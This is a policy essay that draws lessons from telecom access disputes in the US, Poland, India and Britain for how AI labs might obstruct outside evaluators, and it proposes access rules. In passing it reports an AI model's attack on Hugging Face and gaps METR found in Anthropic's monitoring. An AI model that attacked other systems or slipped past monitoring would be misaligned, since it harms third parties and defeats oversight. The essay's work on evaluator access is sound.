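Bell Atlantic began selling long distance in New York on 5 January 2000. The FCC's *Bell Atlantic-New York Authorization Under Section 271 of the Communications Act* (2000) records that rivals' complaints about missing or mishandled orders covered 33,000 orders in November, 60,000 in December and more than 86,000 in January. The increase fits the theory that a company performs worse once it has its reward, in this case permission to sell long distance. An overloaded system explains it at least as well,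 because complaints were already rising before the approval, when the company still had every reason to perform well.

The FCC still had some leverage. Besides the $3 million payment, the settlement required further payments of $4 million, $8 million and $12 million if poor performance continued for two, three and four weeks. The company could avoid these further payments by suspending its marketing and enrollment of new long-distance customers until service improved. The FCC also warned that it might suspend or revoke the company's long-distance authority. Some competitors told Channel Futures that even the full $27 million would be too little.

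### The incentive when the access seeker is an evaluator

A lab that admits an evaluator loses no customers to it, and the evaluator may pay nothing, so both margins drop out of the formula. What remains is the risk of a bad report and the value of a good one. A lab gains by refusing access when:

chance of an adverse finding × its cost to the lab > expected penalty + (chance of a clean report × its value)

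Suppose an adverse finding would cost a lab $500 million in delayed sales, and a credible clean report would bring in $40 million of extra business. If the lab sees a 10% chance of an adverse finding, refusing access saves it an expected $50 million and gives up an expected $36 million, for a net gain of $14 million. Two weeks of the FRONTIER Act's maximum penalty would cancel that gain if the lab were sure it would have to pay. At a 5% chance, refusing access saves $25 million and gives up $38 million, so the lab would invite the evaluator in without any law.

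These invented figures illustrate a weakness of voluntary access: the labs with the most reason to expect bad news are the least likely to let evaluators in. The figures leave out staff time and the risk of leaks, either of which could make even a confident lab reluctant. They also leave out the benefit of learning about a problem early, such as the chance Anthropic got to fix its monitoring after METR found holes in it. A lab might therefore welcome an evaluator's discoveries and resist only their publication.

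No law required the September pledges, which is a serious reason to think labs want outside reports. A lab that wants a believable report also has to give evaluators enough access to produce one.

That last point holds only if customers, investors and officials can tell a thorough evaluation from a shallow one. If they can't, a lab may do best by admitting the evaluator and quietly limiting what she can find. Suppose such limits cut the chance of an adverse finding from 10% to 4%, or from 5% to 2%, and readers trust the report just as much. Before any penalty, the lab's expected gain or loss is:

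| Lab's choice | If full access carries a 10% risk | If full access carries a 5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | −$14 million | +$13 million |
| Refusal | $0 | $0 |
| Quiet limits | +$18.4 million | +$29.2 million |

Even a confident lab that wants an evaluator benefits from limiting the evaluator's access without disclosing the limits. A lab's eagerness to be evaluated is therefore weak evidence that it will be open during the evaluation. Publishing every limit on access would help, because readers could then give less weight to a report based on restricted access.

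### How to tell obstruction from ordinary caution

A lab that is obstructing evaluators would probably restrict access more when its own tests look worrying or a launch is close, whereas a lab worried about secrets or staff time would probably restrict access in much the same way whether it expects good or bad news. Investigators with access to the lab's internal results could check this by comparing the dates of those results with the dates when it refused or delayed requests.

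Knowing who does get access also makes it easier to judge why a lab refused an evaluator. If the lab lets a contractor read a model's activations but refuses an evaluator who would work on the same computers under the same confidentiality rules, security is a poor explanation. The difference might be that the evaluator can publish.

Anthropic's redactions of METR's November assessment don't show whether the company had something to hide, because a lab that didn't could have made the same redactions to keep useful details from competitors.

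One evaluator could apply Mini's method to labs by sending the same request to several of them in the same week and recording when each replied, what it refused and why. With only a handful of frontier labs, the result would be much weaker than a comparison across 22 states. Confidentiality would be another obstacle. Even with AT&T's help, Mini had trouble collecting his data because companies often persuaded regulators to keep the terms of their agreements secret. Evaluators would need the right to publish their requests and the labs' answers, as Transluce plans to do at OpenAI.

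### What could serve as the reward for a lab

Congress could easily offer long-distance entry as a reward because the settlement that broke up the Bell system had barred the Bell companies from that market since the 1980s. Labs can mostly sell what they like, so a government would have to create a new restriction that it could then lift, or offer something else of value.

Permission to release a model would be the closest equivalent. It would be very valuable to a lab, which would need it again for each new model, whereas a Bell company needed permission only once in each state. But a release permit would give a lab no reason to open up a model that it uses only internally, and requiring one would amount to a licensing system, which is a much bigger step than an access rule.

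Government contracts, which Brundage and colleagues favor as an incentive for audits, would be easier to introduce. In the example, the threat of losing a contract worth more than $14 million in profit would stop the less confident lab from refusing access. To stop it from quietly limiting access, the contract would have to be worth more than $32.4 million in profit, the difference between the lab's first and third choices in the table, and the government would have to be able to detect the limits. The incentive would last because contracts come up for renewal, but it would have little effect on a lab that sells almost nothing to the government.

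Congress could also limit the damages a lab owes after an accident if the lab had given evaluators full access. This would cost the government little at first, but people harmed by a model would bear the losses the lab didn't cover, and the lab would have less reason to prevent the harm.

A reward works only if the lab believes the government will withhold it until the lab complies. Schwartz warned that talk of relaxing section 271 could discourage compliance, because a Bell company might hold out for easier terms. A defense ministry that badly wants a particular model would face the same problem, since the lab would know that the ministry was reluctant to walk away.

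The reward should also depend on access, with no bonus for a favorable result. If a lab could win a contract only with a clean report, an adverse finding would lose it the contract as well as delay its sales, giving it even more reason to steer the evaluator away from problems. A government could instead require evidence that the evaluator had run the experiments she asked for, much as the Justice Department, under section 271, wanted proof that rivals could actually use the new systems.

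## How incumbents obstruct access

A firm obstructs access when it accepts a duty to share but carries it out in a way that defeats the purpose. For example, a telephone company obstructs if it signs a contract to lease lines to an entrant and then rejects half the entrant's orders over misspelled street names. This differs from an outright refusal to lease lines, which a regulator can see at once. Obstruction includes sabotaging the service, but it can start earlier, during negotiations.

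Innocent conduct can look much like obstruction to outsiders. A firm's ordering system may really not be ready, or the firm may have a good reason to withhold something, such as its customers' privacy. This is justified if the firm withholds no more than that reason requires. The most useful evidence is often how the firm performs once it wants access to work. If a company takes two years to sign a contract and then, under threat, signs similar ones in two months, most of the earlier delay was probably avoidable.

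A regulator can require a firm to stop rejecting competitors' orders over spelling without proving why the firm rejected them. Evidence of intent matters more when the regulator decides how severely to punish the firm and how much to trust its next explanation.

### Telekomunikacja Polska's internal plans

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 22 June 2011* (2011) is an unusually detailed record of obstruction. It fined Telekomunikacja Polska (TP), Poland's former state telephone monopoly, which owned the country's only nationwide fixed network. From October 2003, TP had a legal duty to let entrants sell broadband over its lines, and the Polish regulator, UKE, later set minimum terms for doing so. The Commission found that TP had abused its dominant position from August 2005 to October 2009.

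Inspectors who searched TP's offices in 2008 found evidence that the chief executive had led a project in 2003 to impede entrants' access to the lines. Executives listed among the project's achievements an unbundling process that made it as hard as possible for entrants to get information about the network. A 2005 presentation described a strategy of minimizing wholesale sales "to protect retail revenues", the motive the incentive formula predicts. The presentation also proposed using a pilot project to delay the regulated wholesale service.

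TP said this evidence was old and fragmentary and that it had never carried out the 2003 project. The Commission replied that an email from the time described the project as under way, and that entrants later faced the obstacles planned in the project.

### The five tactics

**Unreasonable terms.** Entrants that asked Telekomunikacja Polska (TP) for access received a draft contract that fell short of the minimum terms set by UKE, the Polish regulator. For example, UKE gave a new customer up to 14 days to confirm that the connection worked, and charges and the entrant's 30-day cancellation period began only after that. TP removed the confirmation step, so the entrant lost up to two weeks for finding faults, and its customer could be charged before confirming that the connection worked.

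UKE had written model contracts that would have avoided such disputes, but TP refused to use them. The mobile operator PTC offered to sign one, with any additions the two companies thought necessary, but TP refused. Tele2, another entrant, accepted some terms below the legal minimum because it wanted to start selling.

**Delayed negotiation.** TP and each entrant had 90 days to conclude a contract. Of the 103 negotiations that ended in a signed contract, 72 (about 70%) took longer. Excluding 2010, when TP was already under investigation and met the deadline in 10 of 11 cases, 71 of 92 (77%) were late. These counts exclude negotiations in which the entrant gave up or had to ask UKE to impose terms, and TP reported more than 250 negotiations in all.

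Netia, which became the largest of the rivals using the lines of Telekomunikacja Polska (TP), asked for an unbundling contract in April 2005 and got one in April 2007. GH Net, a small firm, waited more than six months for a draft that was due within three days, and by then broadband was no longer a priority for it. Entrants complained that TP sent negotiators who had no authority to agree to anything. After agreeing on a text with TP, Netia once waited 117 working days for TP to sign it, although TP's internal rules allowed at most 17.

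After signing a contract, an entrant had to connect its equipment at TP's sites. TP rejected 269 of 596 requests for unbundling sites in 2007, and 34 of 378 in 2008. A high rejection rate is weak evidence of obstruction by itself, because entrants make mistakes, but UKE inspected some of the sites that TP had refused on technical grounds and found spare room. Netia said it had received several dozen refusals and had no way to check them. When the Commission asked TP why it had rejected orders for the wholesale service, TP gave broad phrases such as "lack of infrastructure".

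From 2007 to 2009, entrants never moved into about half of the sites they had requested, even though TP had found those sites technically suitable. Netia blamed cost estimates it considered inflated.

**Blocked access to lines.** Entrants had to place a further order to activate each new customer's line. TP typically rejected 30% to 50% of these orders for wholesale broadband and 23% to 29% for unbundled lines. In one month in 2007, Netia alone received 5,148 rejections on formal grounds, over 45% of them because of address errors. According to a TP document, most of the mismatches came from TP's own outdated records, and a correct line number and the customer's name were enough to activate the service. TP kept rejecting orders over addresses until August 2009. It sometimes rejected an entrant's order and then supplied its own broadband to the same customer.

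TP gave entrants unreliable information. In 2006, Netia planned its investment around a TP list of 5,615 connection sites. TP's February 2007 list had 11,225 and its August 2008 list had 5,331, so Netia had to redo its analysis each time. Tele2 received a similar list on paper, and when it asked for an electronic version, TP sent a scan of the paper. An online system that should have given entrants this information by late 2006 arrived in April 2010.

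Bad information made the other tactics harder to challenge. Without reliable data about the network, entrants couldn't forecast how many lines they would order, and TP then blamed its delays on their poor forecasts.

### How much of TP's defense holds up

TP argued that it had to reorganize and build new computer systems very quickly while UKE kept changing the rules. It also said that entrants deliberately made unacceptable proposals in the hope of a better deal from the regulator, and that Netia had once submitted three times as many orders as it had forecast.

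Some of these problems were real operational difficulties rather than deliberate obstruction. The European Commission accepted that late activation of lines was mostly a problem in late 2007 and early 2008, and a company opening its network for the first time would have struggled with a sudden rush of orders.

The excuse that the rules were changing is much weaker. TP had known about its basic duty since 2003, and it had requested several of the later changes. It was supposed to propose the first draft of the minimum terms but declined to for a long time. It could also have used the model contracts. The claim about entrants is hard to believe, because UKE's rulings gave entrants no more than the published minimum and often took far longer than 90 days.

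The evidence that TP obstructed access on purpose is its internal plans, four years of conduct that matched them, and its quick improvement when it faced a serious threat. Any one lost order or late signature could have been an accident.

### The fine and the threat that came before it

The fine was €127,554,194, or 3.24% of TP's turnover in 2010, according to EUbusiness' *Commission decision against Telekomunikacja Polska* (2011). The legal maximum was 10%. TP, later renamed Orange Polska, appealed to the EU's General Court, disputing the size of the fine but not the infringement. The court dismissed the appeal in full, according to Shepherd and Wedderburn, a law firm that had represented a trade association of entrants in support of the Commission. The EU's highest court rejected a further appeal in 2018.

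The General Court accepted that the Commission had set the fine without relying on actual or likely market effects. The judgment therefore does not establish how much harm TP did, but it is good authority that obstruction by means other than price can be illegal. It also shows how far European competition law differs from American law, since under *Trinko* breaching a sharing duty is not automatically an antitrust offense.

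The Commission's fine came too late to change what TP did, because most of the obstruction had stopped 20 months earlier. UKE's fines had not stopped it. The largest that the Commission took into account was 33 million złoty (about €8 million), which UKE imposed in August 2007 and TP paid in April 2010, after its appeals. UKE complained that TP planned for such costs in advance. But in October 2009 TP signed an agreement to meet its obligations, because UKE was preparing to impose functional separation, which would have forced TP to run its network as an independent unit.

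The Commission had also opened its case in April 2009, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement was due to UKE alone. Together, the threat to the company's structure and the second investigation achieved more than several years of modest fines had.

### Too few connection points for Jio

India had a similar interconnection dispute in 2016, with much less evidence of motive. Reliance Jio, a new mobile operator, launched that September with free calls. Its customers could reach other networks only through points of interconnection, the links where calls cross from one operator to another. Each link carries a limited number of calls at once, so an incumbent that supplies too few links can honor its interconnection agreement while most calls fail.

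Indian rules allowed congestion to block no more than 5 calls in 1,000 at the points where phone networks connect. The regulator, TRAI, found that calls between Jio and the three largest incumbents, Airtel, Vodafone and Idea, failed far more often. In October 2016 it recommended penalties of 30.5 billion rupees (about $450 million) and concluded that the incumbents appeared to be trying to stifle competition.

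The incumbents replied that Jio had signed up a huge number of customers during what it called a trial, that free calls had produced heavy one-way traffic, and that their agreements gave them 90 days to add capacity. This defense is better than TP's, because free calls could generate more traffic than anyone had planned for, and TRAI had no internal strategy papers like those found in the TP case. But the incumbents had months of warning that Jio was coming, and the failures were too severe to treat as routine congestion.

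Enforcement was slow here too. India's Supreme Court held in 2018 that the competition authority had to wait for the telecom regulator to settle the underlying facts. The government demanded payment only in 2021, and Airtel said it would contest the bill. By then Jio was the country's largest mobile operator. It had survived because one of India's richest companies owned it, and a nonprofit evaluator has no such owner.

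A lab could similarly grant an evaluator full white-box access but provide too little computing power, or allow too few queries, to finish the important experiments. An access rule should therefore specify capacity as well as the kind of access.

### Researchers' access to data from X

TP and the Indian incumbents were obstructing rivals, so neither case shows whether a firm would also obstruct people who only study it. A better test is Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to give qualified researchers access to publicly available data to investigate risks such as disinformation.

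In December 2025, the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million for breaching this duty and two others, which concerned its verification badges and its advertisement archive. X's terms of service forbade eligible researchers from collecting public posts automatically, and the Commission found that X's process for granting access put unnecessary barriers in their way. In the Polish classification, the ban is an unreasonable term and the barriers are obstacles to individual requests. X has challenged the decision in court.

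A firm can obstruct access seekers who don't compete with it, as X has done with researchers. Its motive is less certain, because X sells access to its data. Giving researchers free access could cost it revenue, and a ban on automated collection also keeps AI developers from taking posts without paying. X's 2023 lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had collected posts and reported on hate speech, is clearer evidence that a firm may obstruct researchers because of their findings. A federal judge in California dismissed the suit the next year, concluding that X wanted to punish the group for what it had published.

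A lab resembles X more than TP in this respect, since what it has to fear from an evaluator is the report.

### Disputed conduct by AI labs

Most of the labs' dealings with evaluators have been voluntary, so a lab that limits access usually breaks no law. It is fairer to judge a limit by whether it defeats the purpose of the evaluation that the lab agreed to. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, is specific enough to be a useful yardstick, although some signatories work for evaluators and would benefit from better terms. Under the letter's terms, evaluators would have the same access as a lab's highly privileged staff, except to sensitive data about customers and other outsiders. Redaction would have a time limit and could protect only intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and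 public safety.

#### Terms on redaction and staff remarks

Apollo Research can publish what OpenAI employees say only if OpenAI attests to it or there is independent proof. Suppose an engineer says that a manager told the team to ignore a safety alert, and no document records the order. OpenAI could keep the remark out of the report by declining to attest to it.

Some rule like this is reasonable, since an employee may be mistaken or may reveal a trade secret in passing. But those concerns would justify only a chance to correct errors and a narrow right to redact, and OpenAI has more than that. The agreement, as Mowshowitz quotes it, softens the rule by letting Apollo disclose that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, though not what. The rule would make obstruction easy, but the pilot is too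 new to show how OpenAI will use it.

Redaction rights also have to be judged partly by how a lab uses them. METR had no major complaint about OpenAI's redactions to its report on the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic cut central evidence from the November assessment, but it cited commercial sensitivity, which the letter permits as a reason. The cuts may have been justified, although outsiders can't check.

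#### Short testing windows and limited versions

TP obstructed entrants by making them wait, whereas a lab can obstruct evaluators by giving them too little time before a launch. For example, METR had three weeks with OpenAI's o3, and evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Google gave Britain's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing the model in March 2025. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a safety pledge, but Google said it was honoring its commitments.

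OpenAI has denied that it compromises on safety to move faster. The most likely explanation for the short testing windows is the race to release models, which also leaves the labs' own testers short of time. No public evidence shows that a lab chose a short window to prevent a finding. But a short window has the same effect on an evaluation whatever the motive, so a rule setting a minimum testing time would help.

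The most striking limit on access to a model version came when OpenAI shut down the main model in the Hugging Face attack, so METR couldn't query it. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use the model either. If so, METR had the same access as they did. Shutting down a model that has just attacked another company is a sensible precaution, but it left METR unable to answer some important questions.

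#### Selected information

The attack transcripts that OpenAI first selected for METR led to a draft that METR later had to revise substantially. TP's unreliable lists had a similar effect. But searching for signs of the intrusion was an obvious way to start, and OpenAI supplied a much broader set of transcripts within weeks, while TP took more than two years to give Netia a usable list. The evidence in OpenAI's case points to an honest difficulty, or at worst to carelessness.

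#### The dismissal of three researchers

The Polish tactics do not include pressure on employees who talk to outsiders. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reported that three people had left OpenAI, which accused them of violating its protocols. They were the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, gives both sides of the dispute that followed. OpenAI said on 9 October 2026 that an investigation had found a breach of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. It did not publicly specify what the three had shared.

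Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the attack. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI models monitorable, and the researchers' joint letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

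The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. An employee authorized to talk to an evaluator can still reveal something he shouldn't, and an employer can use a confidentiality rule as an excuse to fire him. In Chan's account, only Korbak linked his dismissal to METR, so the account doesn't show that OpenAI fired three people for helping an evaluator. An outsider would need to see the policy, the messages, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches that had nothing to do with safety.

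The dismissals could weaken later evaluations even if OpenAI was right to make them. An engineer who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong may decide it is safest to tell the next evaluator as little as possible. The three researchers said they feared such a chilling effect. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks labs to shield evaluators from retaliation and to allow candid one-on-one conversations with staff, but its condition on retaliation doesn't mention staff.

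### Remedies for each tactic

TP's 2009 agreement with UKE dealt with most of the obstacles one by one, and much of it could be adapted for AI labs.

| Tactic | Remedy in telecoms | Equivalent for evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Unreasonable terms | The regulator's model contract | A standard agreement that lists permitted redactions and rules for staff interviews |
| Delay | A 90-day limit, and negotiators with authority to agree | A deadline for the lab's reply, and a minimum testing time |
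| Rejected requests | Inspection of the sites that TP had refused | Specific written reasons, an alternative offer, and a right to have someone check |
| Blocked lines or too few connections | No rejections over harmless errors; India's limit on failed calls | Minimum computing power and query limits |
| Unreliable information | A shared online system for network data | Direct search of the lab's records, or random samples from them |

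The early results in Poland were good. In 2010, TP signed contracts in under 38 working days on average. Netia said that TP had stopped rejecting orders over spelling mistakes in addresses, and PTC found it easier to get information about the network. The online system was less successful, as Netia still blamed errors in TP's data for many rejected orders that year.

An incumbent can also use a standard contract as an excuse. GTS Energis, another entrant, complained that TP now read the 2009 agreement so literally that it cited the text as a reason for not acting. A standard agreement for evaluators should therefore state its purpose and let them ask for things it doesn't list, such as a kind of experiment invented after the agreement was written.

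Deadlines did little by themselves. Poland had a 90-day limit throughout the years of obstruction, and an entrant could ask UKE to impose a contract once it had passed. But UKE imposed Tele2's unbundling contract 647 days after the limit. An AI model may be obsolete by then, so an evaluator needs a remedy that works within days. One possibility is a clause in UKE's terms that let an entrant assume a positive reply, which TP left out of its drafts. A similar clause could treat a lab's silence as consent to low-risk requests, such as more queries or another week of testing.

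The Digital Services Act has a good model for handling refusals. When a regulator asks a large platform to give approved researchers nonpublic data, the platform has 15 days to object. It may object only because it doesn't have the data or because access would seriously endanger security or confidential information. It must also propose another way to provide what the researchers need. The regulator then has 15 days to decide. A lab under the same rule could still raise a security objection as a pretext, but it would have to put the objection in writing and offer an alternative that an expert could examine.

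The telephone cases don't show how to address employees' fear of being fired. An access law would need to protect employees who answer an evaluator's questions in good faith and define in advance what they may share. Under a clear rule, Korbak would have known whether he was allowed to send a particular message, and OpenAI would have had to name the rule he broke.

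## Equal treatment as a standard of access

A parity rule requires a firm to give access seekers the same access, speed and quality that it gives itself. The regulator compares the two, so it doesn't need a list of forbidden practices. No such list could cover every way to make access worse, because the firm knows its own systems far better than the regulator does. A regulator that bans obstacles one at a time will therefore usually lag behind the firm.

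An incumbent wants its own customers connected quickly, so the service it gives its retail arm is good evidence of what it can do when it tries. The regulator therefore doesn't have to work out how long a connection should take.

The FCC applied the equal treatment standard to Bell Atlantic's ordering system in New York. According to a notice in the Federal Register (1999), the company had to let entrants order, repair and bill "in substantially the same time and manner" as it did for itself. Where Bell Atlantic had no comparable function, it had to give an efficient competitor "a meaningful opportunity to compete". Evaluators may need a similar fallback, because they sometimes want access that nobody inside a lab has.

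### Equal inputs and equal results

Equal treatment can mean equal inputs, where a firm serves outsiders and itself through the same systems and processes, or equal results, where it may use different systems as long as the outcomes are comparable.

In 2004, some rivals of BT, Britain's former state telephone monopoly, could not promise customers a broadband connection date as early as BT's own retail arm could. BT sold a complete wholesale broadband service called IPStream, which its retail arm used, and another called DataStream, for rivals that supplied part of the network themselves. When BT fitted out a local exchange for broadband, companies using IPStream could take orders and promise dates as soon as BT announced when the exchange would be ready. Companies using DataStream couldn't promise a date until a week after the exchange opened, because BT had not set up their connections in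 advance, according to the *Consultation on undertakings in lieu of a reference* by Ofcom, the British communications regulator.

Under an equal-results rule, BT could have kept both ordering systems if it had connected its rivals' customers about as quickly as its own. Ofcom would have had to collect connection dates for both groups and decide whether any remaining gap, perhaps two days, was large enough to matter.

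Under an equal-inputs rule, BT's retail arm would have had to order through the same system as its rivals and wait in the same queue. If setup took a week, BT's own customers would have waited a week too, giving BT a reason to shorten the wait. This incentive is the main advantage of equal inputs, though the firm may have to rebuild systems it designed only for itself.

Before 2005, British rules were looser than either standard. BT could treat rivals differently if it had an objective reason, such as a difference in cost, or if doing so did no material harm to competition. Ofcom decided these rules had failed, partly because many small differences can add up to a serious disadvantage even when each looks harmless. The case study *United Kingdom* calls this "cumulative materiality".

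### Slow unbundling in Britain

In November 1999, Oftel, Ofcom's predecessor, told BT to start leasing its lines to rivals by July 2001. Between 2000 and 2003, Oftel investigated 11 complaints or disputes about unbundling and issued more than 25 directions and statements. In June 2005, rivals were leasing only 63,000 lines, while BT's own wholesale broadband services supplied 5.5 million.

It took years to settle where BT's rivals could put their equipment. BT first offered them separate rooms in its exchanges. Four months after a complaint that the rooms cost too much, Oftel found that BT was building them as cheaply as it could. But rivals could save more by putting their equipment next to BT's, which BT appeared to be refusing to allow. Oftel told BT that it could not refuse reasonable requests to do this, then had to correct BT's grounds for rejecting requests, and then dealt with BT's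 charges. Rivals did not get the cheaper option on reasonable terms until February 2003.

Space in the exchanges was also scarce at first, so rivals entered a lottery for it, while BT's own divisions got space automatically. Oftel received a complaint but decided that proving unfair discrimination would mean studying BT's dominance one exchange at a time, which it considered too burdensome. An equal-inputs rule would have required BT's divisions to enter the lottery too.

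No regulator ever proved that BT had discriminated unlawfully, and Ofcom accepted that some of its concerns, such as network security, were legitimate. The *United Kingdom* study argues that rivals' fear of unfair treatment was enough to discourage investment, but admits there is little hard evidence for this. Its author had worked as a consultant for Cable & Wireless, a rival that lobbied for BT's breakup.

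### Openreach and the adjudicator

Ofcom could have referred BT to the Competition Commission, which had the power to break it up. To avoid this, BT offered legally binding promises, known as the undertakings, which Ofcom accepted on 22 September 2005. Under them, BT created Openreach, a separate division with its own brand, to run the lines and exchanges. In a speech before the undertakings were published, Ofcom said the new division would have about 30,000 staff.

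The undertakings required BT to supply the listed products to every company, including itself, on the same terms and timescales and through the same systems. The consolidated text from Ofcom (2014) defines "the same" as "exactly the same", with exceptions for trivial differences, security, credit checks and a few other matters. BT had to use each equivalent product for its own new customers from launch, and also had to move its existing customers onto it.

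BT also tied Openreach managers' rewards to Openreach's results rather than those of BT as a whole, so they had less to gain from helping the retail arm. It restricted information sharing between Openreach and its other divisions. A five-member Equality of Access Board, with three members independent of BT, monitored compliance.

Ofcom had already appointed a Telecommunications Adjudicator, Peter Black, in July 2004 to deal with practical disputes over unbundling. BT and its rivals voluntarily agreed to follow his findings. He brought the companies together to fix faulty processes, reported progress every month, and agreed with them on a target of one million unbundled lines by the end of 2006.

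ISPreview, a broadband news site, reported that BT would also cut the annual rent for a fully unbundled line from £105 to £80 on 1 August 2005.

Rivals had unbundled about 15,000 lines when the adjudicator started, according to Comms Business' *It's Official*. Following his monthly reports, ISPreview reported more than 850,000 unbundled lines in 2006 (MarkJ, *Unbundled (Non-BT / LLU) UK Lines Exceed 850,000*), more than 3.195 million in 2007 (MarkJ, *Unbundled (LLU / Non-BT) UK Lines Exceed 3.195m*) and more than 6 million in 2009 (MarkJ, *LLU Unbundled UK Broadband ISP Lines Top 6 Million Milestone*).

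| Date | Unbundled lines | Reforms in place |
|---|---|---|
| July 2004 | About 15,000 | Adjudicator just starting |
| June 2005 | 63,000 | Adjudicator |
| January 2006 | 250,000 | Adjudicator, lower rent, Openreach just opening |
| September 2006 | 850,000 | All three |
| September 2007 | 3.2 million | All three |
| July 2009 | 6.0 million | All three |

The number of lines had already quadrupled before the rent cut and the undertakings, and it quadrupled again by the month Openreach opened. Separation therefore can't fully explain the early growth, although some companies may have invested because they expected it. The *United Kingdom* study concludes that nobody can isolate the effect of any one reform. The total number of broadband customers grew at about the same rate before and after 2005, so the reforms mainly changed who supplied the service and how much control rivals had over its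 quality.

Equal treatment did not guarantee good service. In September 2006, Openreach delivered 78% of routine unbundled lines correctly the first time, against a target of 98%, according to Comms Business' *Telecommunications Adjudicator censures Openreach service*. A year later, the Telecommunications Adjudicator called a failure rate of 15–25% in mainstream repairs "unacceptably high". A firm can satisfy an equal-treatment rule by serving everyone badly, so a regulator also needs minimum standards.

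### New Zealand's move to separation

New Zealand started with much lighter regulation. After it sold its state telephone company, Telecom, in 1990, it had no telephone regulator and relied mainly on general competition law, which led to a long court fight over interconnection prices. A 2001 law created a Telecommunications Commissioner, who recommended against full unbundling in 2003.

The government changed course in 2006. Parliament ordered Telecom to unbundle its lines and divide itself into separate network, wholesale and retail units. The network unit, called Chorus, still belonged to Telecom, much as Openreach belonged to BT.

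In 2011, Telecom split Chorus off as an independent company. The government had made this a condition of taking part in its subsidized fiber program, so Telecom stood to gain from separating, much as the Bell companies did from opening their networks. Chorus then had no retail arm to favor. Splitting a company in this way removes most of the motive to discriminate, which a parity rule within a single company only restrains.

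### Automatic payments in the United States

American regulators relied more on measurement than on separation. When the Bell companies sought permission to sell long distance, they accepted performance plans that compared the service they gave entrants with the service they gave their own customers. If the gap was too large, the company owed a payment set in advance, usually as a credit on the entrant's bill. The entrant didn't have to sue or prove a motive.

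One typical metric is the share of orders that the company completes after the promised date. In an invented example, an incumbent is late on 5% of 100,000 orders from its own customers and 7% of 1,000 orders from an entrant. Some of that gap could be bad luck, so the plan uses a statistical test that divides the gap by the amount of random variation to expect if the company treated both groups alike:

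z = (0.07 − 0.05) / √[0.05 × 0.95 × (1/100,000 + 1/1,000)] ≈ 2.9

Under equal treatment, z would exceed 1.645 only about 5% of the time. The result here is well above that, so the incumbent pays.

The test works well because telephone companies handle so many orders. When AT&T complained about Bell Atlantic's ordering systems in 2000, Bell Atlantic replied that they were handling more than 10,000 wholesale orders a day. With 10,000 entrant orders in the example, the test would detect a gap of about 0.4 percentage points.

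A performance plan requires equal results and makes the company pay for each failure. The payments deter obstruction only if they are large enough. The company can also concentrate on the listed metrics and neglect other parts of the service.

### The costs and critics of separation

Opening a network is expensive even without splitting the company. In Bell Atlantic's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Decision on Key Provisions of the Telecommunications Act*, the company's president said it had spent $1 billion and assigned more than 1,000 employees to the work by the end of 1998. Bell Atlantic had an interest in quoting a large number, but duplicating or rebuilding ordering systems for millions of lines was a major project. Splitting the company adds the cost of dividing shared staff, records and software.

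Some critics also argue that separation weakens investment, because a network and its services are easier to plan together. A retail arm also has less reason to propose a new network product if its rivals can use it from the first day. The European Union allowed for these concerns in 2009 by making functional separation an exceptional remedy, for use only when other remedies have failed.

Ofcom eventually decided that the British version was too weak. Ofcom (2017) accepted that functional separation had limited discrimination in existing services, but BT Group still made the big investment decisions. For example, it decided to invest in ultrafast broadband and chose the technology before consulting Openreach's customers. In 2017, Ofcom accepted BT's commitments to turn Openreach into a legally distinct company within the group, and it released BT from the 2005 undertakings in October 2018,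 as FiberCop recounts.

A firm can also maintain parity on one product while making another more attractive. When Ofcom fixed a minimum price gap between DataStream and IPStream, BT gave IPStream more network capacity at the same price. The price gap remained, but rivals using DataStream lost part of their quality advantage.

### The employee as the comparison

A lab has no retail arm that sells evaluations, so the proposals for AI compare outside evaluators with the lab's employees. The European Commission may request access that includes "all levels of access granted to employees". Charnock and colleagues, several of whom work at the AI governance research organization GovAI, want embedded evaluators to have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments or as senior alignment researchers, who study whether models pursue the goals their developers intend. The AI Evaluator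 Forum wants evaluators to have access to the same systems, data, tools and physical spaces as senior employees responsible for comparable risk assessments.

These are mostly equal-inputs standards. A lab could offer equal results by assigning an employee to run searches and send the evaluator the output. That may be fine for one search, but an investigator often needs the result of one search to choose the next. Suppose a search takes an employee five minutes, while an evaluator waits a working day for each answer. A chain of 40 searches would take the employee less than three and a half hours and the evaluator eight weeks. METR could not search OpenAI's infrastructure itself and worked under a milder version of this limit.

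Evaluators should have parity with employees only in access. An evaluator with the same rights as an employee would be well informed but not independent, because employees can't publish what they find without permission and the lab can dismiss them.

### Which employee?

"Employee-like access" is ambiguous because permissions vary widely between employees, such as an engineer who trains models and an accountant. Even the two comparators that Charnock and colleagues suggest, risk assessors and alignment researchers, could have different access. A risk assessor might be able to read incident reports but have no tools for changing a model's activations, while an alignment researcher might have those tools but not the reports.

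The evaluator's task is a better basis than job title for choosing which employees' access to match. An evaluator testing the monitoring system should get the same access as the team that runs it, and one repeating a steering experiment should get the same access as the researchers who performed it. The agreement could name these roles before the work begins, so that the lab can't switch the comparison to a more restricted employee after a difficult request.

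A lab could still lower the standard by restricting its own risk team's access. A telephone company that slowed its own orders would lose sales, which made this kind of cheating expensive. A lab that gave its risk team less information might lose little money, at least until something went wrong. A rule should therefore require a record of the team's access at the start and an explanation from the lab for any later reduction. The record should also cover new tools as they are introduced. Otherwise, staff could move to a better system while evaluators kept full access only to the old one.

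### When no employee has the access

Parity doesn't help an evaluator who needs access that the lab's own staff lack. The staff may lack it for innocent reasons. A small lab may have no interpretability team and therefore no software for reading activations. An evaluator may also bring a method that the lab has never tried, as Goodfire does with its own software at OpenAI.

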